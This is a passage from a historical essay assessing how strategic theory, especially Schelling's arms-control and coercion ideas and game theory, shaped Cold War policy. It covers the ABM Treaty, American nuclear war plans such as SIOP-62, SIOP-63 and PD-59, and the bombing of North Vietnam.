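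Wohlstetter's criticism helped prompt another attempt at worst-case analysis. In May 1976 President Ford's administration began having outside experts, known as Team B, use the CIA's secret evidence to challenge its estimates. Team B complained that the CIA paid too much attention to hardware and too little to Soviet aims, and concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. The Air Force had started from much the same belief in its 1960 dissent.

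Team B found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines that did not rely on sound, but suggested that it might have deployed one unnoticed. This argument was hard to refute, because a lack of evidence did not count against it. Team B's members did have reason to worry about Soviet missiles, which were becoming more numerous and more accurate.

That worry became the "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy America's ICBMs in their silos. The arithmetic had changed since 1960, because one missile could now carry several warheads to different targets. Suppose the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. The chance that a silo survives is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, so the attack destroys about 910 missiles. If each Soviet missile carries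 ten warheads, the attacker uses only 200 missiles, whereas in the earlier example it used six for every base.

The calculation leaves out submarines at sea and bombers on alert, which could still have devastated the Soviet Union. Ronald Reagan nevertheless campaigned on the danger in 1980 and promised to close the window. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on weapons had grown very little since the mid-1970s. That same year, a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft argued that critics should judge the survival of the silos, submarines and bombers together. The commission still recommended a new ICBM, the MX, and the Air Force eventually deployed 50 in existing Minuteman silos.

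## Arms control theory and the ABM Treaty

Wohlstetter wanted the Air Force to protect its own bombers and missiles. Around 1960, a group of American academics extended this reasoning to argue that if peace depends on both sides being able to retaliate, the United States should want Soviet missiles to be hard to destroy too, and might even do better to leave its own cities undefended. In 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which prohibited each from defending its whole territory against missiles. The treaty is probably the best evidence for the claim that strategic models changed the Cold War.

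### Why defending cities can backfire

Suppose the Soviet Union has 500 missiles with one warhead each, and an American first strike would destroy 80 per cent of them. That leaves 100 for retaliation, which Soviet leaders think is just enough to deter an attack. The United States then builds a defence that can shoot down 80 warheads. This would let through 420 of the 500 warheads in a Soviet first strike, but only 20 in retaliation for an American one. The defence works best against an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles, so Soviet planners may see it as preparation for a first strike.

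They can restore their retaliation by building 400 more missiles. An American first strike would then leave 180 of the 900, and 100 would get past the defence.

| | Soviet missiles | Warheads landing if the Soviet Union strikes first | Warheads landing in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No American defence** | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| **American defence** | 500 | 420 | 20 |
| **Defence and Soviet response** | 900 | 820 | 100 |

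The United States has now paid for a defence that leaves Soviet retaliation just as destructive as before and makes a Soviet first strike much worse. If the Soviet Union also defends its cities, it will be in the same position. Both countries would be safer and richer if they had agreed not to build these defences.

This result depends heavily on how the Soviet Union responds. If it put its missiles in stronger silos, so that 36 per cent survived, it would have 180 left without building any more. A Soviet first strike would then land 420 warheads, and the American defence would have done some good. But if Soviet planners overestimated the defence and thought it could stop 160 warheads, they would want 1,300 missiles. Nobody can test a missile defence against a real attack, so it is hard to talk planners out of such worst-case analysis.

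Defending missile silos, unlike defending cities, helps the defender to retaliate without weakening the other side's retaliation. A ban on all missile defences therefore goes further than the theory requires.

### A break with disarmament

Disarmers wanted fewer weapons and, eventually, none. Schelling set out the alternative in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), the essay in which he had criticised counterforce. He accepted deterrence as the basis of American security and asked how the two enemies could make it less dangerous. He noted that this kind of arms control might cost money instead of saving it, and he left open whether to negotiate for more weapons, fewer or different ones. The two sides could cooperate without trusting each other, as long as both saw that each would be safer if neither gained much by striking first.

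Schelling also doubted that a disarmed world would be stable. A government that secretly keeps 20 missiles adds only 4 per cent to a force of 500. If both sides have cut their forces to 10, the same 20 missiles triple the cheater's force. Cheating brings a larger advantage as arsenals shrink, so he thought an arms race starting from low levels might be more violent.

Schelling acknowledged that a satellite that warns of an attack can also find targets for one, and that few weapons are clearly for first strikes or clearly for second strikes. He also recognized that by the time two governments agreed on what to ban, new evidence might have shown that the ban was a mistake. Critics have given such difficulties more weight than he did. Eric Edelman's *Arms Control* (2021), a paper for the Washington research institute CSBA, endorses the strategist Colin Gray's objection that countries arm because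 of political quarrels, and that the countries most in need of arms control are therefore the least likely to agree on it. Schelling and his co-author Morton Halperin had anticipated this objection and replied that weapons reflect conflicts but also feed back into them.

### Cambridge, 1960

The theory took shape in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Discussion groups in the Boston area had been meeting for about two years to talk about limiting arms, but had found almost nothing to read on the subject. *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American Academy's journal *Daedalus*, was meant to fill that gap. Most of its contributors discussed their drafts at a closed conference in May 1960 with about forty other people, including Wohlstetter, his RAND colleague Henry Rowen, and Paul Nitze, who later helped negotiate the ABM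 Treaty.

The contributors held different doctrines. Kahn, Henry Kissinger and Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wrote for the issue, and so did the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament. Jerome Wiesner, the MIT engineer who chaired the issue's guest editorial board, still wanted total disarmament under an international security system. He thought a comprehensive plan might be easier to negotiate than a series of small steps, whereas Schelling wanted to judge each measure on its merits.

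A separate summer study followed. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012), its participants included Schelling, Halperin, Wiesner, Rowen, the physicists Hans Bethe, Bernard Feld and Victor Weisskopf, and Donald Brennan, a mathematician who had edited the special issue. The study's notes record Schelling's remark that an arms race may be unlimited if each side wants to disarm the other, but may level off if each wants only to retaliate. In the example above, a government that needs 100 warheads to get through can stop building once it has enough, but one that wants to destroy all its rival's missiles needs more warheads whenever the rival adds missiles.

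Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and arms control* (1961) was based on the summer study's discussions. *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, a collection Brennan edited that came out the same year, included Schelling's essay from the special issue.

Schelling and Halperin had tried out their chapters on a Harvard–MIT seminar in the autumn of 1960. The historian David Atkinson, in Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, lists McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Rowen, Carl Kaysen and Abram Chayes among the participants. All five went on to important posts under Kennedy, Bundy as national security adviser. Schelling recalled that officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration.

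Atkinson thinks that historians can rarely trace the influence of academic research on a president so clearly. But he was writing a tribute to Schelling for the Harvard centre that sponsored the book, and the story of the two weeks is Schelling's own. Access is clear without that story, since several of the officials had been in the room. The evidence of influence on policy is weaker, because Kennedy's government did not then act as if it wanted both sides to be equally able to retaliate. It built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and in 1963, according to Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, McNamara told the Senate that a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

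### McNamara, Kosygin and the scientists

The theory became much more useful to the US government a few years later. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and American military leaders wanted a large system of their own. Maurer (2018) explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that President Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone. A treaty would let him avoid the race while holding the Soviet Union to limits as well.

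In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union kept building defences, the United States would have to build more missiles to get through them. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin was furious, and replied that defence was moral and offence immoral. Most people would say the same on first hearing McNamara's argument.

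That September McNamara gave a speech in San Francisco about what he called the action-reaction phenomenon, in which each side's weapons, or even the weapons it might build, cause the other to build more. He said that a heavy defence against the Soviet Union would set off this kind of arms race. In the same speech he announced a light defence against China. He had been looking for a way to satisfy the supporters of missile defence without starting a race with Moscow, so the speech is good evidence that he understood the theory, but not that the theory decided what the government built.

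The action-reaction model was not very accurate as a general law. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force in the late 1960s, when the United States had no missile defence in operation. It was catching up with American missiles, which is a kind of reaction, but not the kind shown in the table. Edelman calls the model mechanical and says that close study of the arms competition shows a much more complicated picture, in which bureaucratic politics and the habits of each armed service also mattered.

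American scientists had been trying for years to persuade Soviet ones that missile defences should be limited. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists from both sides together. At the 1964 conference in India two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued for limits, but most of the Soviet scientists were unconvinced. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty organised a smaller Soviet-American group that kept the discussion going. By 1970 Soviet negotiators were pressing for a treaty to limit defences, an idea Kosygin had opposed at Glassboro.

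Soviet leaders may have changed their minds because of the scientists, but they also had a simpler reason. Between 1967 and 1970 the United States had begun an ABM programme, and its computers and electronics were far ahead of the Soviet Union's. A government that expects to lose a race in defences has good reason to want to stop it, whether or not it has heard of strategic stability. The change of position is about as likely on either explanation, so by itself it is very weak evidence for one over the other.

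### What the treaty said

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One, an interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at roughly 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet ICBMs, with separate limits for submarines.

The ABM Treaty prohibited missile defence of a country's whole territory. It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

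Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) is the best-known argument that the Cambridge theorists were responsible for the ABM Treaty. Adler calls them an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, and a policy they want adopted. No one had experience of nuclear war, so leaders' expectations about it had to come from theory. On Adler's account, this American community developed the ideas, the American government selected them as the basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments built them into the treaty. He acknowledges that the community was made up of several factions. Some members thought conflicting national interests caused the danger and others blamed the weapons themselves, but they could agree on arms control as a first step.

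Adler's account helps explain why the two governments agreed to leave their own citizens undefended, which a list of national interests does not. Governments that wanted to save money and ease tensions could have cut their armies or limited their missiles, and Kosygin plainly hadn't thought of giving up defences as a peaceful gesture. The ban on nationwide defence therefore passes the specific-content test fairly well. The counterfactual is harder to establish, because the people who signed the treaty had other reasons to want it.

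### What Nixon wanted

Cameron argues that the pursuit of stability doesn't fully explain arms control. American leaders also used arms control to keep West Germany and other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and to contain unrest at home and among allies. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests and the 1968 treaty restricting the spread of nuclear weapons fit this description well. Soviet leaders had similar worries. Like Gavin, Cameron gives politics more weight than theory in explaining arms control.

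Nixon wanted an ABM system. He thought he needed it to bargain with, since the Soviet Union was adding missiles and the United States was not. But the Vietnam War had turned much of the Senate against new weapons. In August 1969 the first phase of his system, Safeguard, survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. By late 1970 Nixon had no peace in Vietnam and few other foreign policy successes, so the White House sped up the arms talks to get a result. Weeks before he signed the agreements, he privately wondered whether Americans still "give a damn". After returning, he told Congress, in language very like Schelling's, that the agreements would reduce fear by reducing its causes.

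Nixon therefore seems to have used the theory to justify a deal he wanted for other reasons. But the theorists could still have influenced the outcome, because other people also had to agree to the deal.

The Senate had heard from many scientists. Bethe, who had been at the summer study, wrote a widely read article against missile defence with another physicist, Richard Garwin, in 1968. The Senate was evenly divided, so even a little persuasion could have mattered. But the senators' main complaints were that Safeguard cost too much and wouldn't work, and a senator could believe both without any theory of stability. If the scientists swayed the Senate, they may have done it with engineering advice rather than with that theory.

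Maurer describes how that vote affected the Pentagon. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard saw missile defence as an American strength and wanted all twelve Safeguard sites. After the fight in the Senate they concluded that Congress would pay for only two, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. William Rogers at the State Department and Gerard Smith at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted few sites or none, because they thought defences were destabilising. In April 1970 the United States proposed very low limits, and the Soviet Union accepted them in principle.

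When Laird and Packard later saw signs that Congress might fund more sites, they tried to get out of the deal. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. It would not have asked for this if it had wanted both sides to be equally vulnerable. Nixon and Kissinger eventually decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

Maurer concludes that the treaty served several purposes at once, and the compromise is visible in its terms.

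| Term | For advocates of stability | For advocates of American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **No nationwide defence** | Both sides can still retaliate | The Soviet Union can't build what Congress won't fund |
| **A few sites allowed** | Worse than a complete ban | Engineers gain experience |
| **Research allowed** | Makes a later defence easier | The United States can extend its lead |
| **Right to withdraw** | Unnecessary | The United States can leave once its technology is ready |

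Advocates of disarmament began to support the treaty in the 1980s, arguing that neither side would make deep cuts in its missiles if the other could build defences. By then the treaty had supporters with three incompatible theories of what causes war.

Maurer's evidence weakens the claim that stability theory produced the treaty, but the theorists still had a substantial role. Rogers and Smith argued the theorists' case inside the government, and Smith ran an agency that Congress had created in 1961, when the new ideas were spreading. Without their advocacy, Laird's change of position in 1971 would have met less resistance, and the two sides might have agreed to allow more ABM sites. Some limit on defences was likely anyway once the Senate had balked at them, so the theorists probably influenced how strict the limit was more than whether there was one.

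Wilson's history of strategic stability also raises a problem of timing, since strategists had proposed ways to protect retaliatory weapons before they had the theory. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he adds that they often used the idea to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He says many of them represented weapons contractors and other parts of the national security state, and that they always argued for more research on better weapons.

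This is a serious objection for missile silos and submarines. It is weaker for the ABM Treaty, which came more than a decade after the theory and restricted something that contractors wanted to sell. Wilson also credits the arms controllers with a large effect of another kind. He says they spent enormous energy arguing that disarmament was utopian, and helped shut out more radical change. If he is right, the theory's main influence was on which options governments took seriously, rather than on the treaty's clauses.

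### After 1972

If the superpowers had come to behave more as the theory described, they would have kept city defences small, stopped adding offensive weapons, and avoided threatening each other's ability to retaliate.

The United States and the Soviet Union did keep their missile defences small after signing the treaty in 1972. The United States opened its one site, which guarded missile silos in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, although defending a capital fits arms control theory badly. But neither country had an effective nationwide defence before the treaty, so keeping defences small was more a continuation of earlier practice than a move towards the theory.

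The record on offensive weapons fits the theory less well. The number of launchers levelled off, but both sides fitted their missiles with multiple, separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). By the mid-1980s each side had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, well above its 1972 total. The Pentagon had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, but the United States kept deploying them after the treaty removed that justification.

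MIRVs and better accuracy also raised fears of a "window of vulnerability". In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks". He said negotiators were arguing about numbers of weapons while accuracy, speed and warheads per target made a first strike more feasible in theory.

Cameron's explanation is that American leaders needed allies to believe the United States would fight for them, and thought a technological lead would reassure them even if it had little military value. Laird also insisted on new weapons in return for the Pentagon's support for the agreements, and the administration pressed ahead with studies for the MX missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. To that extent the treaty may have been counterperformative, since winning support for it meant buying weapons of the kind Schelling feared. But the treaty wasn't solely responsible for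 the buildup, because the United States had already begun deploying MIRVs in 1970.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left in June 2002. Russia had refused to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence against countries such as North Korea. Laird's successors saw this as the way the treaty was supposed to end.

The simple version of action and reaction implies that Russia should have started building more missiles. Instead, it signed a treaty in 2002 to cut each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, and another in 2010 that set a limit of 1,550. But in 2018 President Putin announced several exotic weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as an answer to American missile defences. This could be the predicted reaction, sixteen years late and on a small scale, or the defences could be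 a convenient excuse. We can't tell which from Putin's speech.

### Was mutual vulnerability a fact or a policy?

Brennan, the editor of the 1961 collection, was one of the treaty's fiercest critics. In 1971 he popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to ridicule the idea that a government should choose to leave its people exposed to nuclear attack. He saw vulnerability as a policy that governments could drop, as did Reagan, who announced a huge missile defence research programme in 1983.

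Spurgeon Keeny and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued in 1981 that mutual vulnerability was a fact about nuclear weapons that no doctrine could change. Kennedy seems to have reached a similar view by 1963, when, according to Cameron, he realised that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation.

How well a defence protects a country depends on the size of the attack. A defence that stops 90 per cent of 5,000 warheads lets 500 through, which is enough to destroy any country. The same defence lets through only 2 of 20. Against arsenals as large as those of the Cold War, a country was vulnerable unless it had an almost perfect defence. But governments had chosen to build those arsenals, and Brennan could reasonably say that they might choose differently.

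If vulnerability was a fact, the theory did not create it, and the theorists' achievement was to persuade two governments not to make an expensive attempt to escape it. Events since the United States left the treaty in 2002 mostly support this view. It has been free to build nationwide missile defenses for more than twenty years, and by 2025 it had 44 long-range interceptors against a Russian force of well over a thousand warheads. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far more ambitious shield, which he later named the Golden Dome. If it can stop a large Russian attack, Brennan will have been right that vulnerability could be escaped.

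## Deterrence theory, nuclear war plans and the bombing of Vietnam

Governments sign treaties and give speeches partly to impress other people. They keep their war plans secret, so the plans are better evidence of what they intend to do. If game theory shaped American nuclear strategy, its influence should show in the choice of targets and in how the United States used force in war.

Declared doctrine is what a government says it would do with its nuclear weapons, while a war plan assigns specific weapons to specific targets. American declared doctrine changed several times in the 1960s, but the war plan changed much less.

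### The first integrated plan

Before 1960, SAC, the Navy and the regional commands made separate plans and often targeted the same places. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) combined their weapons in one planned attack. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Kennedy on it that September in *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

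Planners started with more than 80,000 potential targets, cut them to 3,729 and covered these with 1,060 aim points. Given enough warning, the United States would have sent 3,267 weapons, about three for each aim point. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, cites Kaplan's figure of 285 million dead. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated all communist countries alike, including any that had stayed out of the war.

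Much of this excess came from the planners' wish to be sure of reaching and destroying their targets. The chiefs required at least a 75 per cent chance that a weapon would reach each aim point. Planners averaged 85 per cent, and Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence that they sought up to 97 per cent for the first 200 aim points. If each weapon had a 50 per cent chance of getting through, meeting the 75 per cent standard would take two weapons and meeting the 97 per cent standard would take five. Planners also demanded very heavy damage. By their criteria, a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had bombed with one 22-kiloton weapon, would need three 80-kiloton weapons.

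"The Origins of Overkill" (1983), by the historian David Rosenberg, gives the standard explanation. According to Burr's summary, Rosenberg found that the Strategic Air Command had become too powerful for the other services to restrain, and that intelligence officers kept finding more targets, which the Air Force used to justify asking for more weapons. Eisenhower shared the Army's and Navy's doubts but could not change the outcome. The single plan itself was partly the result of a bargain between the services. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, recalls in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, that he advised his superiors to stop demanding control of the Navy's Polaris submarines and to ask for a joint plan instead.

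Analysts did contribute to SIOP-62. A secret study for Eisenhower compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on a mixture of the two, and favoured the mixture. But the calculations behind the weapon assignments dealt with hitting targets and did not model how a rival would choose to respond. SIOP-62 therefore fails the specific-content test for game theory.

### "No cities"

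McNamara was appalled by SIOP-62 and wanted alternatives. RAND's William Kaufmann briefed him on one in February 1961. The United States would spare Soviet cities at first but keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy them later, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. Kaufmann's proposal was a strategic model, unlike the arithmetic behind SIOP-62. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had written about game theory, drafted some of the Pentagon's early guidance on the war plan that spring.

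The idea did enter the plan. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes how SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962, divided the attack into three tasks (nuclear forces, other military forces, and cities) and combined them into five options. The case passes the tests of access, timing and specific content. It also does fairly well on the counterfactual test. The Army, the Navy and the White House science adviser had complained mainly about excessive destruction, and planners could have reduced that without any theory of bargaining over cities.

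The planned attacks stayed enormous. Planners still wanted a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and they assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. One insider called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". Lemnitzer had already warned Kennedy that the Soviets might be unable to tell an attack on military targets from a total attack, because many of those targets were near cities and the fallout would kill many millions. If he was right, Soviet leaders would have had no reason to respond with restraint.

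### Assured destruction

McNamara soon stopped emphasising "no cities" and began to talk about assured destruction, the ability to inflict a fixed amount of damage on the Soviet Union after absorbing a first strike. He first set the standard at destroying a quarter to a third of the population and two thirds of industry, and later lowered it to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

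Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith published the estimates behind this standard in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Enthoven, a former RAND economist, had run McNamara's systems analysis office.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 15% | 59% |
| **200** | 21% | 72% |
| **400** | 30% | 76% |
| **800** | 39% | 77% |
| **1,600** | 47% | 77% |

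The first warheads fall on the largest cities, which hold most of the industry, and later ones fall on smaller and smaller towns. Going from 400 warheads to 800 destroys only another 1 per cent of Soviet industry. The curve gave McNamara an argument for refusing more missiles. It is an economist's argument about diminishing returns and does not model any Soviet choices.

It also did not determine the targets. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points in SIOP-62 were military, and SIOP-63 shaped American planning until the mid-1970s. SIOP-63 did include a standard of significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities, but planners had adopted it before McNamara announced assured destruction.

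Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, agreed about the purpose. In *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine* (1980), he told the president that McNamara had designed assured destruction "primarily as a budgetary instrument" and that others had later made it a doctrine. His military assistant, William Odom, gave the same account. Both men were writing some fifteen years afterwards and disliked the doctrine. But it would have suited them to blame McNamara for a plan to kill civilians, and they didn't, so their agreement is fairly good evidence.

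In *History of the Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, Odom (1980) argued that the doctrine had one large practical effect, the neglect of civil defence, since a government that accepts mutual vulnerability has little reason to protect its population. Nixon broke up the office responsible for emergency preparedness in 1973. This is an influence on policy, though Odom was campaigning for civil defence and may have exaggerated it.

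### Did game theory lead to PD-59?

The Nixon administration began to look for smaller nuclear options. A 1974 directive, NSDM-242, ordered planners to prepare them, and the policy was named after the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst. Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which Carter signed on 25 July 1980, went further. It called for forces that could fight a long nuclear war, find new targets during it, and deny the Soviet Union its war aims.

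Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, argues that game theory led to the policy set out in PD-59. On her account, Schelling modelled the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma and defended mutual assured destruction (MAD) as the solution. But once deterrence has failed, retaliating against Soviet cities would kill millions of people and achieve nothing. A player who cares only about consequences would not do it, and a rival who knows this need not fear the threat. Threatening to fight and win is more credible, because carrying out that threat might serve a purpose. Amadae concludes that game theory favours this strategy, which critics called NUTS (nuclear utilization targeting selection), over MAD, and that PD-59 made it official policy.

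Game theorists accept her point about credibility, but a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter. Suppose Soviet leaders would gain 10 from an attack that went unanswered and lose 1,000 if the United States retaliated. Attacking is worthwhile only if they put the chance of retaliation below about 1 per cent. A government that has just lost its cities might well retaliate out of anger, or because officers already had their orders. Schelling's work on threats that leave something to chance relies on this kind of uncertainty.

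The prisoner's dilemma also assumes particular payoffs, which game theory does not require. Amadae herself writes that secure forces and the 1972 agreements had removed any trace of a prisoner's dilemma. Her argument works better as a criticism of strategists who kept using that game than as a result about game theory.

The historical part of Amadae's case depends on Schlesinger, who was Carter's energy secretary until August 1979. She shows that Odom consulted him, which is good evidence of access. She also cites a war game for which American planners wrote a hypothetical Soviet war plan, using Soviet forces in the way they thought best served the Soviet Union. This resembles game theory's assumption that a rival finds the best reply, but armies had officers play the enemy long before von Neumann.

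The drafters gave other reasons for the directive. In his history, Odom says he reviewed the White House's emergency procedures in 1977 and found that the president could lose control of both his forces and the government after a Soviet strike. A visit to SAC the next year persuaded Brzezinski that the problem was real. Odom compared the SIOP to the war plans of 1914, which governments could not reverse once started. He also worried about the growth of Soviet forces, but he never mentions game theory.

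Amadae reports that PD-59's drafters rejected limited strikes meant to have psychological effects, which she associates with Schelling, and preferred the old military principle of destroying the enemy's army. She can fairly reply that people may follow a theory's logic without knowing the theory. But then PD-59 is no more evidence for her explanation than for the simpler one that soldiers wanted to hit military targets, as they always had.

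RAND has a better claim to one part of the new guidance, the "building blocks", which were small sets of targets that planners could attack separately or combine. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) tentatively traces the idea to RAND. If that is right, RAND passes the specific-content test here, but building blocks are a way of organising a target list, not a piece of game theory.

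Politics mattered too. In *Nuclear Employment PD*, Odom and Welch (1980) drafted a note telling Carter that PD-59 might blunt criticism of his response to Soviet forces. Officials' accounts of how much was new in the directive depended on their audience. When Brzezinski wanted Carter's signature, he stressed continuity with Schlesinger's work. A month later, when he wanted the administration to get credit, he called PD-59 "fundamentally different" and NSDM-242 a "misconceived document".

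In December 1980 Odom admitted that the new directives remained "essentially a paper policy" and had not yet significantly affected budgets, weapons programmes or military procedures. According to the National Security Archive, however, PD-59 and NSDM-242 set the pattern for later target planning. PD-59 therefore passes the counterfactual test only weakly, even leaving aside whether game theory was behind it.

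Paul Erickson's history, *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), also makes a direct link between game theory and nuclear strategy look unlikely. In his account, much of the military's early interest in game theory went into mathematical programming, which helps planners allocate scarce resources, and people in many fields adapted the theory to their own purposes. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, accepts that RAND's staff had become disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s, but claims that a general idea of rationality survived. That may be true, but it is much harder to test than a direct link.

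A different strategic model may have influenced PD-59 more. A Pentagon review had concluded from intelligence and the work of Soviet experts that Soviet leaders believed in victory in a nuclear war, and PD-59's drafters wanted to convince them that they could not win. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, objected that Soviet readers of American military writing could easily reach the same conclusion about the United States. Studies since the Cold War suggest that Soviet commanders did not expect either side to win. If two governments each wrongly attribute a doctrine to the other and copy it, both can end up holding it. However, there is little evidence that PD-59 made Soviet planners more confident of victory.

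### Schelling and the bombing of North Vietnam

Amadae also mentions analysts at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency who used the prisoner's dilemma to model Nixon's choice of whether to escalate in Vietnam. Their modeling came too late to affect the decision to start bombing, since the United States began Operation Rolling Thunder, its sustained bombing of North Vietnam, on 2 March 1965, nearly four years before Nixon took office. Officials hoped that gradually increasing the pressure would persuade the government in Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

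This looks a lot like Schelling's theory of coercion. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he distinguished taking something by force from making an opponent hand it over to avoid further pain. He called the use of threats to make an opponent act "compellence", and thought it generally harder than deterrence, which only requires an opponent not to act. For compellence to work, the opponent has to know what to do, and to believe that the pain will stop if he does it and continue if he doesn't. Damage already done is useful mainly as a sign of what may follow.

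The book appeared after the bombing began, so any influence must have come from Schelling's earlier work or from Schelling himself. The most likely route was through John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor and friend of Schelling's who became a senior Pentagon official. McNaughton helped design the bombing options, including a slow "squeeze" that left room for talks, so Schelling clearly had access to someone involved in the planning.

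What Schelling advised is disputed. According to Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), McNaughton asked him in 1964 what the United States should demand of Hanoi and what kind of bombing would achieve it. They could not think of any activity that Hanoi could stop, whose end Americans could quickly verify, and that Hanoi could not simply resume later. Schelling reportedly added that if the bombing did not work within a few weeks, it never would. People who blame him for the campaign can point to the consultation, but if Kaplan is right, his advice was closer to a warning. McNaughton died in 1967 and left no memoir to confirm Kaplan's account.

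Policymakers had reasons for bombing gradually that did not come from Schelling. President Johnson feared that a sudden, heavy attack would bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea. The Joint Chiefs, by contrast, wanted to strike 94 targets much faster. Kuklick's explanation, that officials were copying what they thought had worked in Cuba, does not depend on Schelling's influence either. On 7 February 1965 McGeorge Bundy recommended sustained bombing, though he put its chance of success somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. He thought it worthwhile even if it failed, partly because it would answer the charge that the United States had not done all it could. He would probably have recommended bombing for this reason even without a theory of coercion.

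The campaign matched some specifics of Schelling's theory, such as holding back valuable targets as a threat and pausing the bombing to see whether Hanoi would respond. But it lacked a clear demand that Hanoi could satisfy quickly, which the theory requires. Schelling's ideas may have influenced the form of the bombing more than the decision to bomb.

### What the war games foresaw

In April and September 1964 the Joint Chiefs ran two war games, SIGMA I and SIGMA II, in which teams played the governments involved. McNaughton and Bundy took part in the second. The team playing North Vietnam answered American bombing by sending more troops south, and the American side was drawn into a larger ground war. The games were not proof, because the players were Americans guessing at Hanoi's behaviour. Still, they were a strategic model, and their fairly accurate forecast did not change the decision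 to bomb.

Hanoi behaved much as that team had. It dispersed its industry, moved people out of the cities, repaired its roads and bridges, and got weapons from the Soviet Union and China. American estimates of the number of troops going south rose steeply in 1965 and again in 1966. That summer JASON, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon, found that the bombing had had no measurable effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war at its current level.

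The bombing was counterperformative only if it made the American model of Hanoi less accurate. Suppose bombing will do damage that Hanoi values at 60, and American officials think that winning the South is worth 50 to Hanoi, so they expect it to give in. If winning is really worth 200, they have made an ordinary mistake, and the bombing hasn't made their model any less accurate. But suppose that winning was worth 50 at first, and the bombing makes people so angry that it becomes worth 80. The threat alone might then have worked, but carrying it out made the model fail. Dispersing factories has a similar effect, because further bombing can then destroy less.

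Some evidence supports the second possibility. The JASON scientists thought the bombing had strengthened popular support for the North Vietnamese government, and the dispersal was plainly a response to the bombing. But ordinary error probably explains most of the failure, since Hanoi had started sending regular army units south in late 1964, before Rolling Thunder began, and its leaders had been fighting for a united Vietnam for two decades.

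In August 1964, after reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval bases. Schelling later used the raid as an example of a fitting reprisal. In September, Hanoi's leaders decided to send regular army units to the South. Some historians think the raid convinced them to try to win before the Americans arrived in force, in which case a strike intended to restrain Hanoi helped bring its army into the South.

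## Strategy written to create the situation it describes

Some strategists publish to change what their readers expect of one another. Suppose two governments would each hold back if the other did, but they have never agreed on what holding back means. An author can propose a line that neither should cross. This can work as long as readers on each side expect the other side to treat that line as the limit, even if they don't think the author knows anything special about the other side. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* explains how.

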